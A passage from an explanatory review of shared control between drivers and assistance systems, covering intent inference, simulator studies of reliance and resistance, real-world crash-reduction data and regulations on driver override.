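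A drift is far more dangerous if there is a car in the left lane. Suppose the cost of doing nothing during such a drift is 5. The expected cost of doing nothing is then at least 0.36 × 5 = 1.8, so steering back is better again, even though the driver is probably avoiding something. Braking within the lane might be better than either, if the assistant can brake.

A compromise can be worse than either option. Suppose the right sideways position is 0 metres if the driver is drifting and 2 metres if the driver is avoiding an object, and the assistant aims for the position with the lowest expected squared error. With a 0.64 probability of avoidance, that position is 0.64 × 2 = 1.28 metres, which takes a drifting driver well away from the lane's centre but is not far enough to clear the object. Averaging two safe swerves causes the same problem, but here the assistant is averaging two explanations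 of the driver's behaviour.

The calculation fails in a different way if the designer has not included avoidance. Let the only hypotheses be drifting, with a prior of 0.9, and an ordinary lane change, with a prior of 0.1. Drivers usually change lanes gently, so let the probability of a firm input during a lane change be 0.1. The probability of drifting is then

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.045 / 0.055 = 0.82

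The assistant is fairly confident and completely wrong. Neither hypothesis explains the steering well, but their probabilities must add up to 1, so drifting gets most of the total. The only sign of the error is the denominator, 0.055, which is the probability the assistant gave to a firm input before observing one. Such an input should occur about once in 18 times, which is unusual but not alarming. More evidence would make the error clearer, but the driver has only two seconds.

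### Dream2Assist

*Dreaming to Assist* (DeCastro, Silva and colleagues, 2024) presents Dream2Assist, a racing assistant that infers what the driver intends to do and helps them do it. Four of the researchers also worked on the Princeton safety filter.

The researchers first asked 48 people to race against recorded opponents in a simulator. These drivers tried to overtake in 89% of the runs and succeeded in 70%, and almost half of the runs included a collision, so an assistant had plenty of room to help. From these runs, the researchers defined two pairs of intents: passing the opponent or staying behind it, and keeping to its left or right. The left–right pair is a doubtful description of people, because only six of the 48 had a statistically significant preference for passing on one side.

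The assistant drove with simulated drivers, not with any of these people. The researchers trained the simulated drivers by reinforcement learning, rewarding each one for driving well and also for fulfilling its intent. The researchers saved copies at different stages of training, which gave them clumsy drivers as well as skilled ones.

The assistant contains a world model, a neural network that condenses its observations into an internal state and predicts how that state will change after each action. An intent predictor estimates the driver's intent from the same state. The researchers supplied the correct intent during training, but the assistant has to infer it while driving. The simulator adds the assistant's steering and acceleration to the driver's and clips each sum to the range −1 to 1.

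In the main tests, the assistant's reward at each step was

r_A = r_task − ‖a_A‖ + r*(ŷ)

The task reward r_task covers reaching the finish, staying on the track and avoiding collisions. The second term penalises the assistant for the size of its own input a_A. The last term is the reward that an expert with the inferred intent ŷ would expect in the same situation, so the assistant gains when the joint driving leads to situations where such an expert would expect to do well.

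Because the penalty is not squared, ten corrections of 0.1 add up to the same penalty as a single correction of 1. If it were squared, the penalty for the single correction would be ten times the total for the ten small ones. DeCastro and colleagues chose the unsquared penalty to keep interventions rare, but participants in the Princeton experiment preferred frequent small corrections to rare large ones.

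The tests used a 370-metre straight with a concrete wall on one side and a 960-metre section with hairpin bends and hills. The opponents replayed recorded human drives and did not react to the assisted car. The table gives selected average changes when five imperfect simulated drivers received assistance. "Own reward" measures how well the driving fulfilled each driver's intent, and the last column shows progress with a similar assistant without an intent predictor.

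| Section and intent | Progress | Own reward | Collisions per run | Progress without intent predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hairpin, pass | +71.8 m | −1.2 | −0.2 | −11.3 m |
| Hairpin, stay behind | +60.5 m | +0.8 | +0.1 | −21.1 m |
| Hairpin, keep right | +27.2 m | +2.2 | −0.2 | +10.0 m |
| Straight, stay behind | +57.8 m | −0.1 | +0.1 | −6.1 m |
| Straight, keep left | +5.0 m | +0.1 | 0.0 | +10.8 m |
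| Straight, keep right | −1.1 m | −2.8 | +0.2 | −1.1 m |

Dream2Assist improved average progress in seven of the eight combinations of section and intent, but the driver's own reward fell in four and collisions rose in three. The results also varied widely between drivers. The gain of 71.8 metres, for example, has a standard deviation of 43.9 metres. The assistant clearly helped weak drivers get further around the hairpins. The purpose of inferring their intent was to help them do what they wanted, and the evidence that the assistant did this is mixed.

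Skilled drivers sometimes did better without assistance. When near-perfect simulated drivers tried to pass in the hairpin section, assistance made their progress, speed, collisions and reward worse.

The intent predictor had F1 scores between 0.95 and 1 on the training data, so recognising intent was not the main problem. A simpler network without the world model classified intent about as accurately but regularly steered the car off the track.

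DeCastro and colleagues also switched the simulated driver's intent in the middle of a run, which never happened in the assistant's training. The accuracy of its intent estimates fell sharply from above 90% and took 4 to 8 seconds to recover. At 25 m/s, a car covers 100 to 200 metres in that time, and the dark object is 50 metres away.

DeCastro and colleagues planned to test Dream2Assist with human drivers, but no such trial appears to have followed. The human trials in the Princeton experiment and in *Cyber Racing Coach* tested other systems.

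Other projects have tested related ideas on people in easier settings. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) reports that when 26 novices steered a virtual robot to a target with a keyboard, assistance based on inferred intent made control smoother, with fewer adjustments. *SAFe-Copilot* (2025) describes a system that chooses between a human's driving plan and an automated one. Its 40 scenarios include crossing solid yellow lines to get around an opening car door, which is close to the running example. Survey respondents agreed with the system's choices in 92% of cases. This is encouraging, but it is much easier to approve of a decision in a survey than to cooperate with it while driving.

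### Three recent designs

In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026) handle uncertainty about a human partner by estimating, while the human and robot work together, how deeply the human reasons. They assume that the robot knows the human's goal, that the goal stays the same, and that five precomputed level-k types can describe the human's behaviour.

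The robot does not need to measure the human's input. After each short interval, it compares how the system moved with how it would have moved if the human were of each type. It adds the latest error ρ_j for type j to a running total R_j and converts the totals into probabilities p_j:

R_j ← λ·R_j + ρ_j

p_j = exp(−β·R_j) / Σ exp(−β·R_i)

A λ below 1 gives older evidence less weight, and β sets how strongly differences in error affect the probabilities. With two types, a β of 1.2 and total errors of 0.5 and 1.5, the type with the lower error gets a probability of 0.77. The robot then chooses the input with the lowest expected cost over all the types, instead of responding only to the most probable one.

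The tests were simulations of a standard stabilisation problem and a robot arm with two joints. In the stabilisation problem, the estimated probabilities for a human who mostly reasoned at level 3 were almost exact after 8 seconds. In a separate comparison, the method's accumulated cost was 40% lower than that of a robot that responded only to the most probable type. With the arm, the estimates were much less accurate. After a minute, the robot gave level 3 a probability of 0.36 when the true value was 0.83. The simulated humans drew their behaviour from the same five types that the robot considered, so the tests did not cover people who fit none of them.

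To make the calculation fast, Ascencio Trejo and colleagues use a formula that depends only on the average input expected from the human. This is harmless if every type has the same goal. But if some types were drifting and others were avoiding an object, the formula could produce a compromise like the 1.28 metres above.

Wu and colleagues, whose assistant adjusts the car's speed during a lane change, also take the driver's goal as given. They assume that the driver switches at random between two modes. When driving is easy, the driver focuses more on reaching a preferred speed, and when it is difficult, the driver reacts more to the speed of the car in front. Difficulty depends on the driver's speed and the gap to the car in front. With the values that Wu and colleagues fitted to recorded traffic, driving at 10 m/s becomes difficult when the gap falls below about 16 metres.

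Wu and colleagues estimated from lane changes on a Californian motorway that drivers spend an average of 22 seconds in the easy mode before switching and 9 seconds in the difficult one. The assistant has only an imperfect estimate of the current mode, so they designed a controller that tolerates errors. They specified how often an estimator would be wrong, for instance after 5% of mode changes, but did not build one for real drivers.

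In 100 simulated runs, a disturbance in the leading car's speed grew by 59% by the time it reached the car behind when the driver acted alone, and shrank by 14% with the full assistant. A version with a penalty on the assistant's effort did less well in a test based on recorded traffic, reducing the amplification factor only from 2.28 to 2.02. Nobody drove with the assistant in any of these tests.

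The assumption of random switching also fits poorly with the definition of difficulty. The assistant changes how difficult the task is by changing the car's speed and the gap, and in one simulated run its help shortened the difficult phases. But the controller's design uses switching rates that do not depend on what the assistant does.

In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) represent the driver as an automaton, a set of states with a rule for how the driver responds in each. They started with a simulated driver based on ACT-R, a psychological theory of perception, memory and action that runs as a computer program. A learning algorithm presented this driver with different headways (the time gap to the car in front) and condensed its responses into 13 states. Each state has one transition for each of four headway levels, so the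 automaton has 52 transitions.

A second program then modeled driving as a game against the driver and the traffic, and searched for a strategy that would keep the car behind the one in front, whatever the driver did within the automaton's rules. The resulting assistant accepts the driver's acceleration if it predicts no hazard, gives a hint if the risk is low, and brakes if the risk is critical. In one configuration, it aims to keep the headway above 1.5 seconds and the time to collision above 2 seconds.

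Of the three designs, only this one includes a warning, and it has the strongest guarantee. But the guarantee covers only drivers who behave like the automaton. Hajnorouzi and colleagues planned to test the assistant against the full ACT-R driver and use any failures to improve the automaton, but had not yet done so for their example. They tested simulated car-following on a single-lane road without human drivers. A real driver might ignore the warning.

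None of the three designs would recognise the swerve around the dark object. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues assume a known goal, Wu and colleagues assume a planned lane change, and the automaton of Hajnorouzi and colleagues cannot steer.

### When the partner model is wrong

A designer cannot list every reason a driver might turn the wheel, but the assistant can monitor how well the intents on its list explain the driver's actions. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) describes a robot that helps less when none of its listed intents fits the user's behaviour well, and that can then learn a new one. In tests with a simulated robot arm, the method tolerated some clumsiness, but the researchers warn that it might mistake an extremely clumsy attempt at a familiar task for a new intent.

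This remedy has a more serious drawback in a car. Erratic steering by a driver who is falling asleep may also fit no intent on the list, and the assistant would then reduce its help when the driver most needs it.

A similar remedy is to add "something else" as a hypothesis. The assistant whose only hypotheses were drifting and lane changes might now start with priors of 0.85 for drifting, 0.1 for a lane change and 0.05 for something else. If drivers acting for an unknown reason steer firmly half the time, a firm input raises the probability of "something else" from 5% to 32% and lowers that of drifting from 85% to 55%. This gives the assistant good reason to make a weaker correction, though it still can't identify what the driver is doing. The 50% is also a guess, since nobody can measure how drivers behave for reasons that nobody has thought of.

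These checks are easier to add if the designer separates inference from control. According to *GUIDER* (2026), which concerns remotely operated robots, most shared-control systems tie the estimate of intent closely to the program that provides assistance. GUIDER instead estimates a probability for each possible target, and different assistance programs can use these probabilities. A car designer could test such an estimate on recorded drives before letting it influence the steering.

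Even when the driver's goal is on the list, it may change during the drive. If the assistant treats the goal as fixed, an hour of uneventful driving might reduce the probability of avoidance to 0.1%. The firm steering input that earlier raised it to 64% would then raise it to only 1.6%. The assistant can adapt faster if old evidence fades. If it updates its estimate ten times a second and λ is 0.9, evidence from a second ago counts for about a third as much as new evidence. However, fading also makes the estimate less stable, because a single gust of wind or pothole has more influence. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues included fading in their method but turned it off in their tests by setting λ to 1.

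The assistant's own corrections cause a subtler error, because they change the behaviour from which it infers the driver's intent. In the game with one number, the driver wants to move 2 metres (θ = 1), the assistant pushes right by 1/3, the driver pushes left by 2/3, and the car moves by 1/3. If the assistant ignores its own push and treats the driver as acting alone, it estimates that the driver wants to move only 1.33 metres based on the car's movement, or 2.67 metres based on the driver's effort.

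In this game, the assistant can correct the error by including its own input:

θ = 2u_H + u_A = 4/3 − 1/3 = 1

This works only if the driver reacts to the push as the model predicts. If a driver has given up resisting the lane keeping, the assistant would underestimate how far that driver wants to go. DeCastro and colleagues acknowledge that Dream2Assist infers intent from the joint behaviour of driver and assistant, but argue that the result still mainly reflects the driver's intent, partly because of the penalty on intervention. That is plausible when the interventions are small, but Dream2Assist made larger ones with weak drivers, whose intent is probably harder to read.

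The same problem affects the data for learned models. If an assistant warns only drivers who already look distracted, warnings will tend to precede bad driving in the records, even if they help. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) therefore recommends recording every action the assistant takes, including decisions to stay silent, along with the rule that selected it. It also recommends randomizing the content and timing of messages in suitable simulator studies. Randomizing would separate the effect of a message from the reasons for sending it, but simulator results might not carry over to the road.

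When the assistant cannot tell which explanation is right, it can make a smaller correction. A light push on the wheel hardly hinders an alert driver who is avoiding something. A sleeping driver's arms are probably relaxed, so the same push may be enough to turn the wheel. However, a smaller correction returns the car to its lane more slowly, which could be too slow if another car is alongside.

The assistant can also use a light push to test whether the driver is avoiding an object or drifting. Suppose an avoiding driver resists the push within half a second with a probability of 0.9, and a drifting driver with a probability of 0.1. Starting from 64%, resistance raises the probability of avoidance to 94%, and no resistance lowers it to 16%. These probabilities are invented, and a distracted driver with a tight grip on the wheel might resist without meaning to. The test also delays an avoiding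 driver, who needs a sideways acceleration of 1.8 m/s² instead of 1 m/s² if the push holds the car in its lane for that half second. The tyres can still provide this easily, so a brief push is reasonable at this distance, but it would not be if the object were only one second away.

Asking the driver in words takes longer still. It makes sense for lasting preferences, such as how much distance to keep from lorries, and answering takes little attention on an empty road. A driver can announce a planned lane change by switching on the indicator, but a driver who has just noticed a dark object in the road is unlikely to do so.

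## How drivers adapt, and whether crashes fall

Just as the assistant estimates what the driver has seen and wants, the driver forms beliefs about what the assistant can detect, and when and how forcefully it will intervene. Drivers form most of these beliefs during uneventful driving, but the beliefs matter most in an emergency.

### What drivers believe about the assistant

In the running example, suppose the driver notices the dark object and assumes that the assistant has recognised it too. It then seems reasonable to let the assistant brake. But the assistant has not recognised the object, so neither of them acts for the first second. A driver can also make the opposite mistake and resist the assistant, for example when it steers away from a car in the blind spot and the driver thinks this is clumsy lane keeping.

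A driver who knows what the assistant can detect can also misjudge when it will act. Emergency braking may wait until a collision is less than a second away. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) gives the example of 0.8 seconds, which is 20 metres at 25 m/s. A driver who expects gentle braking from 50 metres may decide that the system has failed and start to swerve. Hard braking in the middle of the swerve then surprises the driver and uses up grip that the tyres need for turning.

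Some drivers are wrong about whether the assistant is on. If a tap on the brake switches off the automated steering and the driver doesn't notice, the driver will still expect the car to steer itself. Psychologists call this a mode error, which means acting as if a machine were in one mode when it is in another.

Experience does not reliably correct these beliefs. Suppose a driver starts with no idea how reliable the assistant is, then sees it respond correctly *n* times without a failure. Under a standard rule, the probability of another success is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 99% after 100 successes. This estimate is sensible if the next hazard resembles the first 100. But if those were all cars, and the assistant recognises only 20% of tyre fragments, a driver who expects 99% for tyre fragments overestimates the assistant's success rate about fivefold.

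Drivers seem to become less watchful when automation has always worked. de Winter and colleagues cite an experiment in which people braked later in a critical situation after using automation that had always worked than after using automation that had worked half the time. A more reliable assistant can therefore be more dangerous. In an invented example, an assistant fails in 1 of 100 hazards and the driver catches 90% of the failures, so 1 hazard in 1,000 gets past both. If engineers halve the failure rate but the driver, now less watchful, catches only 70%, the figure rises to 1.5 in 1,000. With a smaller loss of vigilance, the more reliable assistant would still be safer.

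### Two learners on one wheel

Some assistants also learn from the driver. In haptic shared control, the assistant can learn which line the driver prefers from the driver's corrections, while the driver learns the assistant's target from the forces on the wheel. Abbink, who helped define shared control, calls this two-way learning symbiotic driving.

A simple model shows what can go wrong. Let *d* be the driver's line through a bend, in metres towards the inside from the lane centre, and let *a* be the assistant's line. After each bend, both parties move part of the way towards the line that the other has just taken:

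d ← d + m(a − d)

a ← a + n(d − a)

The gap between the driver's line and the assistant's is multiplied by 1 − m − n at each bend. Suppose the driver starts at 0.6 metres, the assistant starts at 0, and the driver learns faster (m = 0.3, n = 0.1). After five bends the gap is less than 5 centimetres, and the conflict at the wheel has almost gone. But the lines converge on 0.15 metres, much closer to where the assistant started, because the slower learner moves less. The assistant could easily misidentify this line as the driver's preference.

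If the driver and the assistant both adapt quickly, they can overshoot. When each moves 80% of the way toward the other's behaviour, the assistant cuts the next bend more than the driver does. The designer can steady the process by slowing the assistant's learning, but then the driver has to do more of the adapting. A software update can also change the assistant overnight, so what the driver has learned about it may no longer apply.

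Most experiments on driver adaptation last an hour or two at most and keep the assistant's program fixed, so they show how the driver learns but not how the assistant does.

### Driving faster, and losing the support

When steering becomes easier, drivers may use the spare capacity to go faster. Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017) tested this with 24 people in a simulator in *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?* The participants drove a car 1.8 metres wide along 13.9 kilometres of curved road, in a lane 2.2 metres wide with cones on both sides. They had to drive as they normally would while hitting as few cones as possible. Each person drove without guidance and with three kinds of haptic guidance, in varying order.

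| Guidance | Average speed | Time above 125 km/h | Time off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105.7 km/h | 9.8% | 7.2% |
| Continuous | 113.3 km/h | 23.8% | 3.4% |
| Continuous, fading out from 125 to 130 km/h | 106.4 km/h | 5.3% | 3.3% |
| Only when the car was about to stray | 108.3 km/h | 13.4% | 3.9% |

People drove significantly faster with continuous guidance than without it. At a braking rate of 8 m/s², the increase in average speed lengthens the stopping distance from 54 to 62 metres. The drivers still spent less than half as much time off the road as they did unaided, so they gave up only part of the safety gain.

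The other two designs produced no statistically significant rise in speed. The evidence is good for the fading version, because drivers also went significantly slower with it than with continuous guidance. It is weaker for the version that acted only on larger errors, because average speed with that version lay between the two extremes and did not differ significantly from either. The narrow lane made guidance unusually valuable, so the effect could be smaller on an ordinary road.

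A driver who has come to depend on guidance that fades at high speed loses it when mistakes are most dangerous. Melman and colleagues took their idea of correcting only larger errors from an earlier simulator experiment. Its 32 participants drove at a fixed 100 km/h, and the guidance switched off without warning 41 metres before a right-hand bend.

With strong guidance, drivers' maximum deviation from the lane centre in a comparable bend averaged 0.27 metres, compared with 0.44 metres unaided. After the guidance was switched off, the average was 0.68 metres, compared with 0.46 metres when the same people had driven without guidance all along. This after-effect passed quickly, and an ordinary car 0.68 metres off centre is still inside a 3.6-metre lane. Guidance that acted only on larger errors left no detectable after-effect, probably because drivers had been steering for themselves nearly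 all the time.

Loss of skill would be a slower and more lasting version of the same problem, but de Winter and colleagues found little experimental evidence for it. In a 1958 study, people learned to keep a model aeroplane on target and returned up to two years later. They had become worse, but those who had been away for a year or more recovered in about 15 minutes. Drivers who resume manual control on a quiet road might have time to recover in this way, but not if they have two seconds to avoid an object. Some Tesla Autopilot users told interviewers they felt uneasy when they returned to a manual car, which could reflect lost confidence as much as lost skill. To settle the question, researchers would need to have one group of drivers give up manual driving for months while another continued.

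Shared control may not protect skills either. Research on learning movements suggests that physical guidance can hinder learning. The Princeton drivers who lost their safety filter were slightly slower in the end than those who had never had one, though that difference could have been due to chance.

### When either party can miss an obstacle

Reliance and resistance can both cause crashes, and the way the driver and the automation share or trade control affects which is more likely. In *Who's the Boss?*, Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020) compared three schemes for sharing or trading control, using 11 drivers in a simple simulator at the University of Michigan. The car travelled at a constant 10 m/s along a winding 850-metre track with ten obstacles on its centreline. Each obstacle became visible 40 metres ahead, which gave the driver four seconds to respond.

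In each run, the researchers hid two obstacles from the driver and two others from the assistant, and both could detect the remaining six. The drivers knew this, but not which obstacles were hidden from whom. Each person drove with every scheme three times.

In the autopilot scheme, the assistant steered and the driver could take over by pressing a button. In the active safety scheme, the driver steered and the assistant forcibly turned the wheel when it predicted a collision. In haptic shared control, both applied torque throughout, and the driver could overpower the assistant. The table shows how many obstacles the car hit under each scheme.

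| Scheme | Both could detect it | Only the assistant could | Only the driver could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 5 of 198 | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 |
| Active safety | 3 of 198 | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 |
| Haptic shared control | 1 of 198 | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 |

A driver or assistant working alone hit every obstacle it could not detect, which was 20% of the total. Together they hit between 1.8% and 6.7%, depending on the scheme. But they also hit nine obstacles that both could detect, and neither hit any of those alone.

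In the 19 hits under active safety, the assistant had detected the obstacles and was steering around them, but the drivers often refused to let go of the wheel. They knew that some obstacles would be invisible to them and that the assistant might help, but this was not enough to make them yield when the wheel moved for no visible reason.

With autopilot, the same people let the assistant steer around obstacles they could not see, because it had been steering all along. When the assistant missed obstacles, the drivers avoided all but one of them but steered away late. The car was first a metre off the centreline 8.3 metres before the obstacle, compared with 11.0 metres under active safety. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that the drivers waited because they expected the assistant to react. Drivers using haptic shared control also steered away late, at 9.7 metres, when only they could see the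 obstacle, so keeping their hands on the wheel did not stop them from relying on the assistant.

Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that haptic shared control performed best overall. It produced the tightest paths around obstacles, but the collision results support only a narrower claim, that active safety was worse than haptic shared control and autopilot when obstacles were hidden from the driver. The schemes did not differ significantly for other obstacles. Haptic shared control had three hits on hidden obstacles and autopilot had four, which is no real difference. Even if every obstacle counts as an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval for a hit rate of 3 in 66 is about 1% to 13%.

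The result for active safety also depends on the mechanical link between the driver's hands and the tyres, which a steer-by-wire car would not have.

### The debate over sharing and trading

De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink spent about ten years debating in front of their students at Delft whether cars should share control with the driver or trade it. De Winter begins the published version with six pitfalls of traded control. Drivers can lose skill, or lose track of the road or the system's mode. Their workload can jump from too little to too much. They may also take more risks, rely on the system too heavily, or stop using it.

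Abbink argues that haptic shared control reduces nearly all of these problems, because drivers who keep steering stay attentive and can feel when the assistant goes wrong. His best evidence is a simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues in which the automation failed silently just before a curve. Every driver who had been supervising it left the road, while those who had been sharing control stayed in their lane. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with a similar result, in which 24 drivers reacted faster to silent failures under haptic shared control than under traded control.

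De Winter replies that a total failure at the entrance to a curve would be extremely unlucky, and that the everyday benefits of haptic shared control are tiny. In the speeding experiment, which he and Abbink reported together, continuous guidance reduced the average distance from the lane centre from 87 to 74 millimetres. Drivers can also lose track of which mode the system is in under shared control, because the forces are sometimes too weak to feel, and unwanted forces may lead them to switch the system off.

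De Winter's strongest evidence comes from another Michigan simulator experiment, in which the assistant steered around a pedestrian. Under traded control, the assistant disconnected the steering wheel so the driver could not interfere. De Winter used the results to estimate the number of collisions in 1,000 emergencies if the assistant steered correctly in 99% of them and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. The estimates were 10 collisions under traded control, 55 under strong haptic guidance and 228 under weak haptic guidance. Most of the extra collisions under haptic guidance would happen because the driver interfered with a correct manoeuvre.

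This is a serious argument against leaving the driver a veto in an emergency, but the estimate covers only real emergencies. An assistant that can swerve by force might also swerve when the road is clear. If every false swerve caused a crash under traded control, and a driver with strong haptic guidance could prevent half of those crashes, the two schemes would break even at 90 false swerves per 1,000 real emergencies. Above that number, the veto would prevent more crashes than it caused. Since cars spend far more time on clear roads than in emergencies, the assistant would need a very low rate of false alarms to stay below the break-even point.

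De Winter and Abbink also disagree about whether automatic emergency braking belongs in the debate. De Winter counts it as successful traded control, because the machine takes over the brakes. Abbink excludes it as a last-moment safeguard, and De Winter accuses him of using a definition to exclude a counterexample. Abbink is right that the driver's situation differs. Drivers don't generally keep accelerating because they trust emergency braking to stop the car, but they do look away from the road when a system has been steering well for half an hour. The success of emergency braking is therefore evidence in favor of brief takeovers, but it is little evidence about long periods of supervision.

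Petermeijer, the referee, ends close to the 2018 view of Abbink and colleagues that control should be traded only where the driver has ample time to take over. That rule is hard to apply in a town because, as he points out, nobody knows in advance how much time the driver will have. He also faults Abbink for assuming that drivers whose hands are busy are paying attention. There is little evidence for or against that assumption.

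### Crashes on real roads

The evidence in this debate came mainly from simulators. The largest source of data on crashes on public roads is a partnership between carmakers and the American road safety agency, NHTSA. According to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, the members make decisions by consensus, so carmakers have a say in studies of their own products, but the nonprofit MITRE analyzes the data.

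PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combines equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police reports from 16 states. It compares vehicles built with a system to vehicles built without it. To allow for differences in how much people drive, the researchers used quasi-induced exposure, which compares the crashes a system should prevent with control crashes it should not affect.

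Control crashes are those that automatic emergency braking should not affect. Suppose cars without the system run into the vehicle ahead 1,000 times for every 1,000 control crashes, and cars with it do so 500 times for every 1,000. The estimated reduction in these rear-end crashes is 50%. Driving twice as far should double both kinds of crash, so differences in distance driven should not change the estimate.

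| Equipment | Crashes counted | Reduction, all crashes | Reduction, moderate injury or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Running into the vehicle ahead | 49.1% | 55.3% |
| Pedestrian emergency braking | Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 8.5% | 7.9% |
| Lane departure warning alone | Leaving the road, no other vehicle involved | Not significant | Not significant |
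| Warning and lane keeping | Same | 5.3% | 9.2% |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | Same | 4.4% | 10.6% |

For pedestrian braking, "all crashes" means those with at least a possible injury, because police reports miss many crashes without injuries. PARTS calls an estimate statistically significant if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The overall estimate of 8.5% for pedestrian braking is significant, but the intervals are too wide to show whether the system works better in severe crashes than in mild ones. The lane-keeping estimates are also significant, both for all crashes and for those with moderate injuries or worse, but the difference between the two could be due to chance.

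Emergency braking is the most successful of these systems, though it halves only one type of crash. It has also improved. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* reports that an analysis of the same vehicles earlier in 2025 found a reduction in those crashes of 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for 2021 to 2023.

PARTS data record whether a car was built with lane keeping but not whether the system was on at the time of the crash, so they may understate its benefit. If half the drivers had switched it off and gained nothing, a 5.3% reduction across all equipped cars would mean about 10.6% among those who used it. The higher figure is more useful to a buyer who will leave the system on, and the lower one to a regulator deciding whether to require it, because the system can fail by annoying drivers into switching it off.

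Differences between drivers and vehicles can still distort the comparison. Someone who pays extra for safety equipment may also keep a longer gap to the car ahead, and would hit it less often even without emergency braking. If the control crashes are those in which the car is hit from behind, this caution barely changes their number, so the estimated benefit of the equipment includes the effect of the driver's caution. Better headlights or tyres on newer models could bias the estimate in a similar way. PARTS adjusts for driver, vehicle and road conditions, but it cannot adjust for habits that police reports don't record. Such differences alone are unlikely to explain a reduction of nearly 50%, but they might explain one of 5%.

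PARTS did not evaluate stability control. The United States has required it on new passenger cars since the 2012 model year, so the study had no vehicles without it for comparison. Older cars that lack it also differ in many other ways.

Supervised partial automation is harder to judge because drivers choose where to use it. Suppose a system has no effect on safety, and cars crash once per million kilometres on motorways and four times per million kilometres on other roads. If drivers do 90% of their assisted driving on motorways but only 30% of their manual driving, the crash rates will be 1.3 per million kilometres with the system on and 3.1 with it off. Comparing these rates would wrongly suggest that the system prevents 58% of crashes.

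The lane-centring row in the table comes closest to a field estimate for partial automation, because lane centring provides its continuous steering. Cars with lane centring had no clear advantage over cars with only lane keeping. But the records again do not show when drivers were using it, so a benefit on motorways could cancel out harm elsewhere, or the reverse.

In *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used news reports from 2015 to 2025 to compare crashes in which driver assistance was on with all other reported crashes. About 65% of the assisted crashes happened at night, compared with 29% of the others. The odds that a crash involved assistance were 4.6 times as high at night as by day (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 5.2). Where reports of assisted crashes mentioned driver behaviour,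 29% blamed distraction, compared with 10% for the other crashes.

These differences are consistent with over-reliance, but they don't show that assistance makes night driving more dangerous. Drivers may use it more on long night journeys, and journalists may find a distracted driver more newsworthy in an automated car. Zhao and colleagues have no figures for the distance driven with assistance on, so they cannot calculate a crash rate. Their confidence interval is narrow because they had many reports, but it doesn't account for how journalists chose which crashes to cover. The article also gives two different totals for assisted crashes, 4,669 in the text and 2,258 in the tables.

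Systems that briefly correct the driver should be judged separately from partial automation that runs continuously. Emergency braking prevents many rear-end crashes, and lane keeping probably prevents a few cars from leaving the road. These results don't show that a system that drives for an hour prevents crashes, because in an hour the driver has time to become bored, speed up or look at a phone.

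Simulator results cannot show whether partial automation reduces crashes. All the runs with two parties in the first Michigan experiment add up to about 84 kilometres, with an obstacle every 40 to 50 metres to keep the driver alert. To find out, researchers need to know how far the same drivers travel with the automation on and off, on the same kinds of road, and how often they crash in each case.

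## Who should prevail when driver and assistant disagree

A driver who can overpower the assistant will spoil some of its correct manoeuvres and prevent some of its mistaken ones. The designer has to decide in advance whose input will prevail, without knowing whether the driver or the assistant will be right in a given disagreement.

### Ability, permission and final authority

Engineers use "authority" loosely for several things, and a party can have one without the others. The ability to act is physical and depends on the party's action set. Permission to act comes from the designer or the law. Final authority is the power to determine the car's motion when the driver and assistant conflict.

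An emergency braking system can physically stop the car at any moment, but its program lets it do so only when a collision looks imminent. Even then, in many cars it lacks final authority, because the driver can cancel the braking with the accelerator. A sleeping driver nominally has final authority but cannot use it.

Whoever has final authority by design can also lack it in practice. In the Michigan experiment with hidden obstacles, the active safety scheme let the assistant turn the wheel by force, but drivers who refused to let go often overrode the assistant.

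When the driver's and assistant's inputs are blended, Wang and colleagues call the weight on each input "authority", but this weight measures influence rather than final authority. With equal weights, each party can cancel the other's input but can't impose its own, so neither has the final say. Their open questions include how to divide authority according to what each party does well.

### Four possible rules

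The simplest rule is that the driver always prevails. The assistant may push on the wheel or brake, but the driver can overpower or cancel what it does. It can still be useful, because drivers often don't resist its corrections.

Under another rule, the assistant prevails in defined emergencies. This rule depends on defining an emergency in terms a computer can check, such as a collision less than 0.8 seconds away, rather than "the driver is making a mistake". Carmakers are moving in this direction. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports that Tesla is adding Automatic Collision Evasion to customers' cars, a feature that allows the driving software to intervene while a human is driving manually. Permission to intervene does not by itself determine whether the software or the driver prevails if the driver steers the other way.

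A designer can also let the stronger or longer input prevail, as haptic shared control does. This treats effort as a sign of conviction, which is often reasonable because a driver who has seen an obstacle will push hard. But people also push hard when they panic, and a frail driver may be right but too weak to override the system.

Finally, authority can depend on the driver's state, so that an alert driver has more than a drowsy one. This works only if the assistant can estimate that state well and alert drivers are usually right.

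### What vehicle rules require

The law mostly lets the driver prevail. UN Regulation No. 79, which covers steering equipment and applies in Europe, Japan and many other countries, requires that the driver be able to override steering assistance at any time by a deliberate action. For lane keeping, the force needed at the rim of the steering wheel may not exceed 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag. An alert driver swerving around an obstacle can apply more force than that. UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, also requires an override in systems that control steering and speed together while the driver supervises.

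UN Regulation No. 152 requires that the driver be able to interrupt automatic emergency braking by a positive action that shows awareness of the emergency. The regulation's examples are using the indicator and pressing the accelerator to the floor ("kick-down").

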